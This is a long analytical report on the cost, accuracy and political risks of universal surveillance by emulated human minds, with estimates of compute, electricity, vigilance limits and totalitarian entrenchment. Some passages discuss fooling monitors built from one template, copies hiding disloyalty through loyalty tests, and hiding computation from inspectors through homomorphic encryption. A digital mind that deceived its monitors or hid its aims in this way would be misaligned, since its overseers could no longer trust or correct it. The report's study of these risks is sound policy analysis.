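The cost depends on how much computing a brain needs, how much a chip supplies, and what the chip costs to rent. The first is by far the least certain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats three estimates from the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. A model that treats each neuron as a simple unit that either fires or stays silent needs about 10^18 operations per second, because it would update 10^15 connections a thousand times a second. Simulating the electrical currents along each neuron's branches takes 10^22, and simulating the cells' chemistry as well takes 10^25. Nobody knows which level would preserve a person's judgment and loyalty.

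AI Impacts also gives a lower range, about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second, assuming that brains and computers do similar amounts of arithmetic for each signal they pass along a network. A program might get that low by updating a connection only when a signal crosses it. If each connection carries about one signal a second on average, and each update takes ten operations, the total is 10^16 operations per second.

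Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak on 16-bit numbers. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent one, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A brain model that needs 10^18 operations per second would occupy a thousand H100s and cost $2,740 an hour, about 170,000 times the budget.

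Renting newer chips would not change this much. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 in late November, and the B200 is only about two and a half times as fast. Buying chips would help more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Google's TPU v6e chip provides 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each) for each dollar Google pays its suppliers. At that rate, the chips for one watcher would cost $4.4 million. Over five years of continuous use, that is about $100 an hour, still 6,300 times the budget, not counting servers, buildings and electricity.

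Both calculations assume that the chips run at full speed, but they would not. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, large brain models spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory. He estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 similar chips and would still be slowed by memory access. In the closest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 on 14,000 chips. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, with guessed wiring and five to ten times too few connections. One hour of simulated time would have taken 1.7 million chip-hours, or $4.6 million at the H100 price. That probably overstates the cost of Fudan's older machine but gives an idea of how far current simulations are from both calculations.

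Watchers copied from one template could save some memory by sharing one stored wiring diagram, as a chatbot's users share one set of model weights. Each watcher would still need its own record of everything that changes as it thinks.

The table applies the H100 rental price to each estimate. The last column assumes the cost falls by a factor of 1.49 a year, the trend discussed below.

| Brain model | H100s needed | Cost of one hour | Power | Year the hour costs 1.6 cents |
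|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of AI Impacts' range, 10^16 | 10 | $27 | 18 kilowatts | 2046 |
| Simple neurons, 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 | 1.8 megawatts | 2057 |
| Simple neurons, limited by memory (Schons) | 20,000 or more | $55,000 | 35 megawatts | 2065 |
| Electrical detail, 10^22 | 10 million | $27 million | 18 gigawatts | 2080 |
| Chemical detail, 10^25 | 10 billion | $27 billion | 18 terawatts | 2098 |

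### The electricity

An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, so a thousand chips draw about 1.75 megawatts. Eight billion watchers, each using a thousand chips, would draw 14,000 terawatts, about 4,000 times the world's average electricity output and 8 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Existing hardware could run relatively few watchers. By the same estimate, all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts, enough for some 17,000 watchers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, enough to watch the inhabitants of a large village.

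At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one emulated hour would cost $175, about 11,000 times the budget of 1.6 cents. That budget would run a 160-watt machine for the hour. A living brain uses about 20 watts, so a watcher that cheap seems physically possible. But eight billion 160-watt machines would use more than a third of the electricity the world now generates.

Physical limits are a bigger problem for the bottom two rows of the table. Ordinary chips erase information as they compute, and erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A 160-watt machine doing 10^25 operations per second would have less than a hundredth of that energy per operation. At 10^22 operations per second, it would have enough to erase about five bits per operation, but ordinary arithmetic on 16-bit numbers erases more. If a faithful emulation needs that much detail, one-to-one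 watching will probably never fit the budget on ordinary hardware, regardless of the price trend.

### What makes watching cheaper

Running the watchers faster would not reduce the total computation, because each hour of thought takes the same amount at any speed. A watcher running a thousand times faster than a human brain could review a thousand people's recordings in the time a human-speed watcher takes to review one person's, but it would need a thousand times as many chips while running. Running the watchers slowly doesn't save computation either. It might let the operator use idle machines at off-peak prices, but the watchers would notice everything late.

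Watching less does help. If the yearly budget per person is B and an emulated hour costs c, the share of a person's time that the operator can watch is B / (8,766 × c). At $140 a year this gives:

| Cost of an emulated hour | Watching per person | Year on the 1.49 trend |
|---|---|---|
| $2,740 | 3 minutes a year | 2026 |
| $100 | 84 minutes a year | 2035 |
| $10 | 14 hours a year | 2041 |
| $1 | 23 minutes a day | 2047 |
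| 10 cents | 3.8 hours a day | 2053 |
| 1.6 cents | all the time | 2057 |

At today's prices, the world could spend over a trillion dollars a year on watchers and still give each person less attention in a year than the Stasi's employees could in theory have given each East German in a week.

Watching less closely would stretch the budget further. People sleep for about a third of their lives, and a motion sensor can cover most of that time. A watcher can also monitor ten feeds at once, as guards in control rooms do, though none of them closely. Together, these measures cut the cost by a factor of 15, leaving a gap of about 11,000-fold. To close it, software would have to pick out five seconds of each person's waking day for the watchers to see.

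That is roughly the High-tech Panopticon. It is much cheaper than one-to-one watching, partly because AI models can already read camera images for far less than an emulated watcher could. But it would miss the plots that one-to-one watching is meant to catch.

The operator could instead keep full-time watching for a short list of suspects. At $2,740 an hour, watching one person for a year costs $24 million, so $1.12 trillion would cover about 47,000 people. If there are 8,000 would-be attackers, in line with Bostrom's figure of one in a million, the list could include about five innocent people for each attacker. Nobody can currently draw up a list that accurate. Bostrom imagines a frightened public that would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which suggests he expects the evidence to be imprecise.

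For a short list, human officers would also be much cheaper. Employing 4.2 of them at $50,000 each costs $210,000 a year, or about $24 for every hour of watching. On the 1.49 trend, an emulated hour would fall to $24 around 2039, assuming a working emulation exists by then. Until the price falls that far, the case for emulated officers would have to be that they are more trustworthy than human ones.

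### When it might become affordable

According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. That estimate is based on only twelve quarters, and most of the gain came at once with a new generation of chips. However, Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, which is also about 49 percent a year over nine years.

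At that pace, the cost of an hour falls tenfold in just under six years. An hour that costs $2,740 today would cost 1.6 cents around 2057, or between 2051 and 2066 across Epoch's range. Starting from the purchase price of Google's chips gives an earlier date of about 2048. A government that felt threatened enough to spend 10 percent of world output would gain only about six years.

Uncertainty about how much computation a brain requires matters much more than uncertainty about chips. Estimates run from 10^16 to 10^25 operations per second, and each power of ten moves the date by nearly six years, so the dates in the first table cover half a century. Forecasts of when anybody will emulate a human brain are about as wide, so the hardware for one-to-one watching might be ready decades before or after the first emulation.

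Past forecasts give reason for caution. The 2008 roadmap, in the figures that AI Impacts repeats, forecast that a million dollars would buy 10^18 operations per second by 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, and by 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. At the end of 2025, that much computing cost about $4.4 million in Google's chips or $26 million in H100s. On the current trend, the price will fall to a million dollars between 2030 and 2034, which is between the two forecast dates.

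Rental prices do not always follow the price of performance. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) finds that the median price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although part of the rise may come from changes in which chips were on offer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise for the H100 and attributes it to a surge in demand for AI models. A government that wanted emulated watchers would have to bid for chips against everyone else who wanted them.

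A more optimistic calculation uses the growth in total computing, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports as 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued, the 17,000 watchers that the world's chips could run at the end of 2025 would become eight billion by about 2039. But most of this growth comes from higher spending, which cannot keep rising that fast for so long. Cheaper chips would supply a factor of about 240 over those years, so spending would have to grow about 2,000-fold. Buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025 on the chips that Epoch tracks, so they would have to spend over three times the world's annual output.

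### When the watched can be copied

So far this report has assumed eight billion people to watch, but that number would grow in a world with cheap emulations. Shulman expects that emulations might quickly outnumber humans because they could do almost any job more cheaply, and that businesses would keep copying them until their wages fell to the cost of the hardware they run on. An emulation could plan an attack as well as a human could, and perhaps better, since it could work with copies of itself that share its aims.

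Suppose that the world's computers can run N emulations, that H biological people are alive, and that each human and each working emulation has one watcher. If W is the number of watchers, then N − W emulations are left to do other work, and W = H + (N − W), so W = (N + H)/2. When N equals H, every emulation is a watcher. When N is ten times H, 55 percent of emulations are watchers. As N grows, the share falls toward half. This calculation assigns nobody to watch the watchers, so checking them would have to rely on tests and resets.

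Watching should be measured in hours of thought rather than number of watchers. An emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human lives through about six weeks in an hour, too fast for a watcher running at normal speed to follow. Its watcher has to run just as fast, which means paying for the same amount of computation again.

Shulman suggests that an emulation economy might double every few weeks. If its growth depends on the number of emulations doing productive work, a country that uses half of its emulations as watchers would take twice as long to double its economy. In the time a rival without them doubles ten times and grows about a thousandfold, the country with watchers would double five times and grow 32-fold. Shulman expects countries that regulate emulations to face this kind of pressure, and thinks they might drop the rules to keep up. One-to-one watching of emulations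 would therefore need an agreement that covers every serious competitor.

Watching an emulation can be cheaper than watching a human, because an emulation lives in a data center and can act on the outside world only through connections that an operator could monitor. If Hanson is right that a thousand or so templates would dominate the economy, a few thorough examinations would also cover a large part of the population, at least among copies that have not run long enough to change much. Copies that have run for years and diverged would still need individual attention.

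Cheaper chips do not solve this problem, because they lower the cost of running residents as well as watchers. Suppose that emulations produce nearly all of the world's output and that nearly all of their cost is computing. Then 1 percent of output buys about 1 percent of all emulated hours, whatever a chip costs, and each emulated resident is watched for about 14 minutes in every 24 hours of its experience. That is over seven times the attention the Stasi's employees could in theory have given each East German, but far less than one watcher for each resident. Biological humans would by then be a small minority, and watching all of them around the clock would cost almost nothing.

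## What the watchers would catch and what they would miss

Suppose that chips become cheap enough for everybody to have a watcher. The force succeeds if a watcher recognizes an attack in preparation while the police still have time to stop it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state making full use of today's surveillance technology could do this for "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities, but he doesn't estimate how many. Success depends on how long, visible and distinctive the preparations are, and the same weapon can be easy to catch in one of these respects and nearly impossible in another.

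### An afternoon, a year and a computer

At one extreme, Bostrom imagines a thermonuclear bomb that "any halfwit" could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. One-to-one watching suits this case because the builder works in plain view and the watcher needs no long memory. But if the work could pass for a lamp repair until the last 20 minutes, the police would have only 20 minutes to arrive. They might manage that in a city but not at a farm an hour from the nearest station, and a builder who is willing to die will ignore a voice from his tag. Stopping such builders everywhere would require keeping officers or drones within a few minutes of every person on Earth, and paying for them on top of the watchers.

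The watchers would also have to know what the bomb looks like. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that comes from spreading true information, and the recipe for the bomb is one example. A human force would have to teach it to billions of officers, some of whom would pass it on. Emulated watchers would run for only an hour on machines the operator controls, so they would have nobody to tell. But a thief who stole one copy would still have the recipe. The operator could reduce this risk by giving the watchers only a vague description, but they would then raise more false alarms.

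A plot that takes months of laboratory work gives the police plenty of time but can be harder to recognize. If five people spend a year making a deadly germ, they have to talk to each other, so their watchers can go by words as well as gestures. But the laboratory work itself may look just like vaccine research. A retired detective could not tell the difference, so the operator would need a second template with a biologist's training, and even she would often have to judge by the person's intentions. A lone plotter who never mentions his plan may give her little to go on, even if the operator has solved the memory problem that hourly resets create.

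An act that happens entirely inside a computer is even harder to catch. Bostrom argues that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see everything people type and everything on their screens. This would work against someone who writes an attack program by hand, although the program may resemble those security researchers write to test their own defenses. It would work less well against someone who types one harmless-looking instruction and leaves the software to run for a month. It would fail if the plotter were an emulation, with no hands or screen to watch.

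Bostrom and Shulman therefore hold that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. An inspector with full access to the machine could do much of this, but they warn that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. The hardest case is probably homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data and return a scrambled answer without unscrambling it. An inspector would see only arithmetic on meaningless numbers. Present methods multiply the cost of a computation by thousands or more. If a simple emulation costs $2,740 an hour, an encrypted one would cost millions, so few plotters could hide a whole mind this way, though smaller programs would be much cheaper to hide.

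### Eighty who get through

If one person in a million is a plotter, there are 8,000 worldwide, and a force that stops 99 percent of them misses 80. The world would survive if each of those 80 destroyed a building. If each killed everyone in a city of two million, 160 million people would die, about twice as many as in the Second World War. That is 2 percent of humanity, well short of the 15 percent that Bostrom counts as devastation. If any one of them could start a pandemic that kills billions, stopping 99 percent would be almost useless.

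The table shows how good the watchers would have to be in that last case. It assumes that they miss each plotter independently.

| Share of plotters stopped | Number who get through, on average | Chance that nobody gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 80 | practically none |
| 99.9 percent | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 99.99 percent | 0.8 | 45 percent |
| 99.999 percent | 0.08 | 92 percent |
| 99.9999 percent | 0.008 | 99 percent |

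Once the police had arrested the first 8,000 plotters, they would face only newcomers. If the group renews itself over about 50 years, 160 new plotters would appear each year. A force that stops 99 percent of them would let through about three every two years, which is still far too many for the worst weapons.

### Eight million false alarms

If the watchers wrongly reported one innocent person in a thousand each year, they would report eight million innocent people a year, or about a thousand for every plotter caught in the first year. In later years, with only 160 plotters to find, they would report about 50,000 innocent people for each one.

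Bostrom's frightened public might accept a hundred innocent people jailed for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio even in the first year, the watchers could wrongly report at most one person in 10,000 a year. With hourly watchers, that is one false alarm in 88 million hours of watching. A human guard working full time would need about 42,000 years to watch that long, so no guard could have demonstrated such a record.

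He also mentions a cruder policy for a panicking state: jailing anybody whose chance of attempting a city-destroying act seems above 1 percent. If the estimates were accurate, this would jail at most 99 innocent people for each plotter. But when only one person in a million is a plotter, the evidence has to multiply the odds about 10,000-fold to reach 1 percent. If each clue doubles the odds and a plotter drops one every three days, that takes 14 clues, so somebody has to watch for six weeks and remember what they saw.

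An alarm could lead to a visit from an officer instead of jail. Eight million alarms a year is about 22,000 a day worldwide, few enough for an officer to ask each person what is going on. If the visits cleared 99 percent of the innocent, 80,000 of them would remain under suspicion, or about ten for each plotter. If 5 percent of the plotters talked their way past the officer, about 400 would go free, five times as many as the watchers had missed. Bostrom also mentions a milder measure, barring people under weak suspicion from getting the equipment they would need. That could work for laboratory supplies but not for common materials such as glass.

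The visiting officers would have a dispiriting job. They would find one plotter in a thousand visits at the start and one in 50,000 later, and people are bad at finding things that rare. Analysts who defend computer networks do similar work, sorting through large numbers of automatic alerts, most of which are false, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

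### Tired guards and rare targets

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how he built a test that imitated the radar screen. For two hours, observers watched a line like a clock hand move in steps across a plain white background and had to spot its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

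This is a problem for a force that resets its watchers every hour, because the steepest part of the decline happens within that hour. The decline comes even sooner on a more demanding task. In a test described by Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) in *Beyond detection rate*, people watch a stream of images and respond only to those that stay up for 1.12 seconds instead of the usual 0.8, and their performance drops within three minutes. An operator could reset the watchers every few minutes, but each one would then remember even less.

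Rest is another remedy. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research since Mackworth, who found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. An operator could give watchers the same breaks, but each copy would have to keep running while it rested, because nothing changes in a paused mind. Another copy would have to cover for it, which would add 10 percent to the cost.

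Psychologists disagree about what declines. Observers may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a real signal from a harmless one, or their criterion may shift so that they need stronger evidence to raise an alarm. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell. Others have since challenged this, partly because many observers raise so few false alarms that the two explanations are hard to separate, and partly because people may stop paying attention for a while. The dispute matters little to an operator, because a fresh copy starts with the template's original sensitivity, criterion and attention.

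The rarity of plotters is a separate problem. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes work by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If watchers missed 30 percent of plotters, 2,400 would get through.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more likely to answer that nothing was there, with their threshold for reporting a target shifting by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably decline. Radiologists and airport screeners did no better than novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true effect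 may be smaller than the average.

A reset may not cure this, because the shift seems to depend on what people expect to find, and every fresh copy already knows that hardly anyone is a plotter. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In some experiments where people sort things into categories without feedback, they make the opposite error, stretching a category to cover milder cases as it becomes rarer. A watcher who had seen no plots for months might start to see amateur chemists as sinister. Hourly resets should prevent that, since the stretching builds up with experience.

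One experiment gives more hope for short shifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L's. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some people and in 50 percent for others. After one search in four, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more of the rare targets, but once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, rarity explained little more. They still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, and they note that their questions may have pulled wandering minds back to the task and that a hidden weapon is much harder to spot than a T.

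An emulation of someone whose mind wanders will have the same problem, and a fresh start only delays it. The operator can do better by choosing a template who rarely drifts off, and searchers do differ in how well they find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, among them making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was a short burst of searches in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right, though it also increased false alarms. A human screener would need such a burst repeatedly, but an operator could put the template through one, save its state, and start every copy from there.

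None of these experiments used targets nearly as rare as the ones watchers would look for. Caruso and colleagues found few studies in which targets appeared less than 1 percent of the time. In breast screening, about three or four women in a thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A plotter is one person in a million. At that rate, if each volunteer did 1,420 searches, as in the 2026 experiment, it would take about 700 volunteers for a single target to appear. Emulations would at least make the experiment possible, because an operator could run the same saved state a million times.

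Hospitals often have two people read each scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cancers among the scans improved sensitivity no more than having two readers did. An operator of emulated watchers could add a second reader by starting another copy.

### A hundred copies, one opinion

A second reader helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Bostrom's citizen panel, in which ten votes out of 100 are enough to alert the authorities, depends on its members making different mistakes.

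A panel of people who are individually poor judges can be very accurate if they judge independently. Suppose that each citizen has a 30 percent chance of noticing what is wrong. On average 30 of them vote to pass the scene on, and the chance that fewer than ten do is about four in ten million. The panel also protects the innocent. If each citizen has a 1 percent chance of finding a harmless scene suspicious, the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million.

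Suppose the panel instead consists of 100 copies of one template, all started from the same saved state and shown the same recording. If the program runs the same way each time, all 100 reach the same verdict, so the panel misses 70 percent of the plots and reports 1 percent of the harmless scenes, just as one copy would. Adding some randomness to each copy would help with scenes the template finds borderline, but not with a sign whose meaning it does not know.

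Real citizens are not fully independent either, since they watch the same news and share the same prejudices. If none of them would recognize a certain kind of plot, a larger panel will not find it.

Separately made minds can share mistakes too, as AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. If 100 forecasters had errors correlated at 0.78, their average would be only about as accurate as that of 1.3 independent forecasters. Part of the correlation may be because some questions are hard for everybody. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models,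 and on which models and questions one includes.

A government would be tempted to use a single template anyway, because it would want the best one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because its failures happen all at once.

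If every watcher is copied from one template, a plotter who learns to deceive his own watcher can deceive everybody's, and he can publish the method. The obvious remedy is to use several templates, but how much this helps depends on how the operator assigns them. Suppose a trick has a one in ten chance of fooling any given template, and all 8,000 plotters know the trick.

- If every watcher comes from one template, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody gets through and a 10 percent chance that all 8,000 do.
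- If each resident has one watcher drawn at random from ten templates, about 800 get through on average.
- If each resident has three watchers from different templates and any of them can raise the alarm, about eight get through on average.

The average number who get through is the same in the first two cases. If one success would end civilization, the single template is safer against this trick, because it gives a 90 percent chance of survival. Random assignment gives only about 35 percent, the chance that the trick fools none of the ten templates. But plotters would try other tricks, and the chance that a single template would resist 20 unrelated ones is only 12 percent.

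Variety protects people best when different templates watch the same person. But using three watchers instead of one would triple the computing, and on the price trend for chips it would take almost three more years to become affordable. False alarms could also triple, to 24 million a year. The operator could instead require two of the three watchers to agree before raising an alarm. If the templates made their mistakes independently, false alarms would fall to about 24,000 a year, but the trick would then get about 224 plotters through on average. The drop in false alarms would actually be smaller, since an innocent person who looks suspicious to one watcher probably looks suspicious to the others.

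Each additional template is also another mind the operator has to trust. The operator would have to repeat the staged tests for each one, so ten templates would need ten million tests to provide the same assurance as a million tests of one. If each template that passed still had a 1 percent chance of hiding some disloyalty, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one of the ten did. A disloyal template could not hide a plot if two others were watching the same person, but it could accuse innocent people. On balance, a few templates seem better than one, at least if the operator has the resources to have them overlap.

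The operator could try to get variety more cheaply by giving copies of one template different careers before saving them. Some might spend a year with bomb disposal teams and others in hospitals. But if a copy has changed enough to notice different things, its loyalties may have changed too. Resets are meant to prevent this drift, so each new version would need testing again.

### People without watchers

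All these numbers assume that everybody has a watcher. If one country of 80 million people refused to take part, about 80 plotters would live there unwatched, as many as a worldwide force would miss at 99 percent detection, and more plotters would move there. Bostrom writes that even a well-run state that refused out of respect for privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Its neighbors could search travelers and cargo at the border for bombs, but would have little chance of stopping an infected traveler who did not yet have symptoms.

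Governments would also want exemptions at home. Ministers, intelligence officers, soldiers and the engineers who run the watchers all have secrets that a state would not want a watcher to see. Exempting one person in a thousand would exempt eight million people, about eight of them plotters at the average rate. These eight would be more dangerous than most, because officials can get weapons that others cannot, and an engineer could switch off somebody else's watcher. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen observes that surveillance systems have usually had little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it suggests that simple improvements are still untried. Separate institutions could, for instance, watch each other's staff.

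Even complete coverage would do little about dangers that come from governments. Bostrom gives the example of a weapon that lets whichever side strikes first escape almost unharmed, so two frightened states both have reason to attack. A watcher beside every general would learn of a planned first strike, but would report it to the government that had ordered it. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help. He notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people, and better surveillance could strengthen those abilities. It might also make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it at least as plausible that the overall effect would be harmful unless states had a reliable way to settle disputes.

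## How the same watchers could serve repression, and what might prevent it

No government has ever managed to watch everybody, mostly for practical reasons. Secret police forces had too few watchers, some of them were corrupt or unwilling, and reports came in faster than anyone could read them. Emulated watchers would remove most of these limits for any government that ran them, including one more worried about dissent than about homemade weapons.

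### What has held secret police back

The Stasi could have given each East German at most 13 minutes of attention a week, so it had to choose its targets, and people it overlooked could organize. It left behind more than 100 kilometers of shelved files, and one officer had to write each page and another had to read it before it could lead to an arrest.

Computers eased only part of this load. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance from spying with the example of a private detective. A detective who puts a woman under surveillance reports where she went, whom she talked to and what she bought, while one who spies on her bugs her home and reports what she said. Phone companies and banks have long recorded movements and purchases automatically, but until recently only a person could follow a conversation and judge what it meant. Emulated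 watchers could do that too, and each would have only one resident to follow.

The reluctance of police and soldiers has probably limited repression as much as their numbers have. In Leipzig on October 9, 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed police and soldiers waiting for them did not attack. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* attributes soldiers' hesitation to fire on civilians to their moral agency. A faithful emulation would have moral agency too. In 1989, thousands of officers each had to decide whether to obey, and the government could not know in advance how many would. But a government with emulated watchers would need only one obedient person to copy, and it could test the copies in a thousand staged uprisings before relying on them.

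The watchers could not arrest anyone themselves, and human police officers could refuse to do it for them. This limit would disappear if copies of the same template also controlled armed drones and robots. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should build autonomous security or military forces unless several groups in society jointly supervise and control them.

Repression also requires much less accuracy than protection does. A force has to catch practically every plotter to stop a homemade plague, but only some of the dissidents to frighten a country. In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan concludes from the Soviet Union after Stalin that a government can keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

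Suppose that each watcher recognizes what it sees only one time in ten. The watchers would miss 7,200 of 8,000 plotters working alone. But 20 people at a banned meeting bring 20 watchers with them, and if those watchers err independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one reports the meeting. A group of 20 that met ten times would have less than one chance in a billion of going unnoticed. Copies of one template tend to miss the same things, so the group's real chance of going unnoticed would be higher. Even so, watchers too unreliable to stop a lone bomber could still break up an opposition. False alarms would also trouble a repressive government less, because arresting the wrong people spreads fear.

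### Why totalitarian regimes ended

A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every area of life in order to remake its people. Caplan writes that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that the best thing to say about them is that the main ones did not last long. He concludes that they could have lasted much longer.

Caplan's clearest case is Nazi Germany, where Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator and only a crushing military defeat removed his party. Stalin and Mao avoided such wars and ruled until they died. Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended in their countries because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the popular idea that their systems collapsed because they did not work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions,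 and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

Succession was therefore the weak point. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, killed far fewer people, released most of the slave laborers and let some of Stalin's critics publish, which demoralized the party's believers. His successors stopped the public discussion but grew old, and reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find. In 1985 they chose 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms, and six years later the Soviet Union broke up. In China, Deng Xiaoping began dismantling Mao's system within a few years of Mao's death. Caplan thinks the Soviet leaders could have prevented the collapse by considering only hard-liners for leader, and that Mao could have made his system more likely to last by having men like Deng killed.

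Caplan argues that new leaders tended to be moderate because they could see how people lived elsewhere. Senior officials were the most likely to have seen richer and freer countries firsthand, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then learns nothing from abroad and falls behind until its neighbors are strong enough to remove it at little risk.

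The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits, because the Soviet bloc regimes fell together and amount to about one observation. North Korea is a partial counterexample. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports that the Kim family has ruled for 76 years and has handed power from father to son twice without liberalizing. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a correspondent, Alcorn, doubts that families can keep producing such rulers, because a brutal and effective founder will probably have a more ordinary son. Caplan agrees that this is a good point.

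### How copies could make one last

Stable totalitarianism is total political control that lasts for centuries or indefinitely. Caplan does not think better surveillance would produce it. He argues that past totalitarian regimes were already extremely stable without cameras in every home, as long as their leaders believed in them, and that the real danger to them was secret skeptics inside the party. He worries more about technologies that affect succession. Brain scans might expose skeptics, drugs might make people docile, genetic screening might keep independent minds out of the party, and life extension might keep the same leader in office.

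Emulation would offer versions of several of these at once. A party could require every candidate for high office to be scanned, then place copies of the candidate in staged situations where disloyalty seemed safe. It could also fill the middle ranks with copies of a single believer, leaving few skeptics to promote. Shulman cites Caplan's chapter when he warns that copies could create a permanent totalitarianism. The copies' saved states would not age, and each new copy would start with as much conviction as the last.

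Watching the elite would also become affordable long before watching the public. At $2,740 an hour, watching a thousand senior officials one-to-one would cost $24 billion a year, which a large state could pay today if it had a working emulation. If the cost followed the price trend for AI chips, it would fall below $1 billion around 2035. A camera cannot see a private doubt, as Caplan says, but a watcher who understands people and remembers months of one official's conversations might notice it. By Gorbachev's account, he told his wife on the night before his appointment that the country could not go on living as it did. They were walking in the garden because they did not hold serious conversations indoors.

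The leader could become an emulation too. An 80,000 Hours podcast page reports Caplan's view that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia today, and notes that Anders Sandberg, co-author of the brain emulation roadmap, disagrees. If an emulated Stalin ran continuously for centuries, his views might change as much as any successor's. If his staff reset him regularly, he could learn only what was in his notes. Two copies of him might also fight each other for power, since copying would preserve his willingness to kill rivals.

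Bostrom and Shulman expect that better coordination technology could also make despots harder to overthrow and reduce their need to satisfy the wider elite, and that governments might become able to stop their people from revolting against a war. Rulers might hear more of the truth too, because a copy that expects to be deleted within the hour has little to fear from an angry boss. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, which Caplan blames on both the concentration of power and the fear of bringing bad news.

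A repressive government would still face pressure from freer countries. If it replaced its officials with copies of one mind, it would probably adapt badly, and the cost of its watchers would slow its growth. Caplan's solution for the tyrant is a world with no free countries, where rulers could let science and the economy stagnate because nobody could overtake them.

Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. His estimate depends heavily on the number of independent countries. If that number does not fall during that time, he puts the chance at 0.1 percent, and if it falls to one, at 25 percent. If those were the only two possible outcomes, his figures would imply about a one in five chance of a single world government, though he does not make that calculation. These are one economist's guesses,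 and he wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the matter.

Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about half a percent per century. That is close to the estimate by 80,000 Hours of below 1 percent over roughly the next century. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two estimates define the outcome differently and 80,000 Hours calls its own calculation highly simplified.

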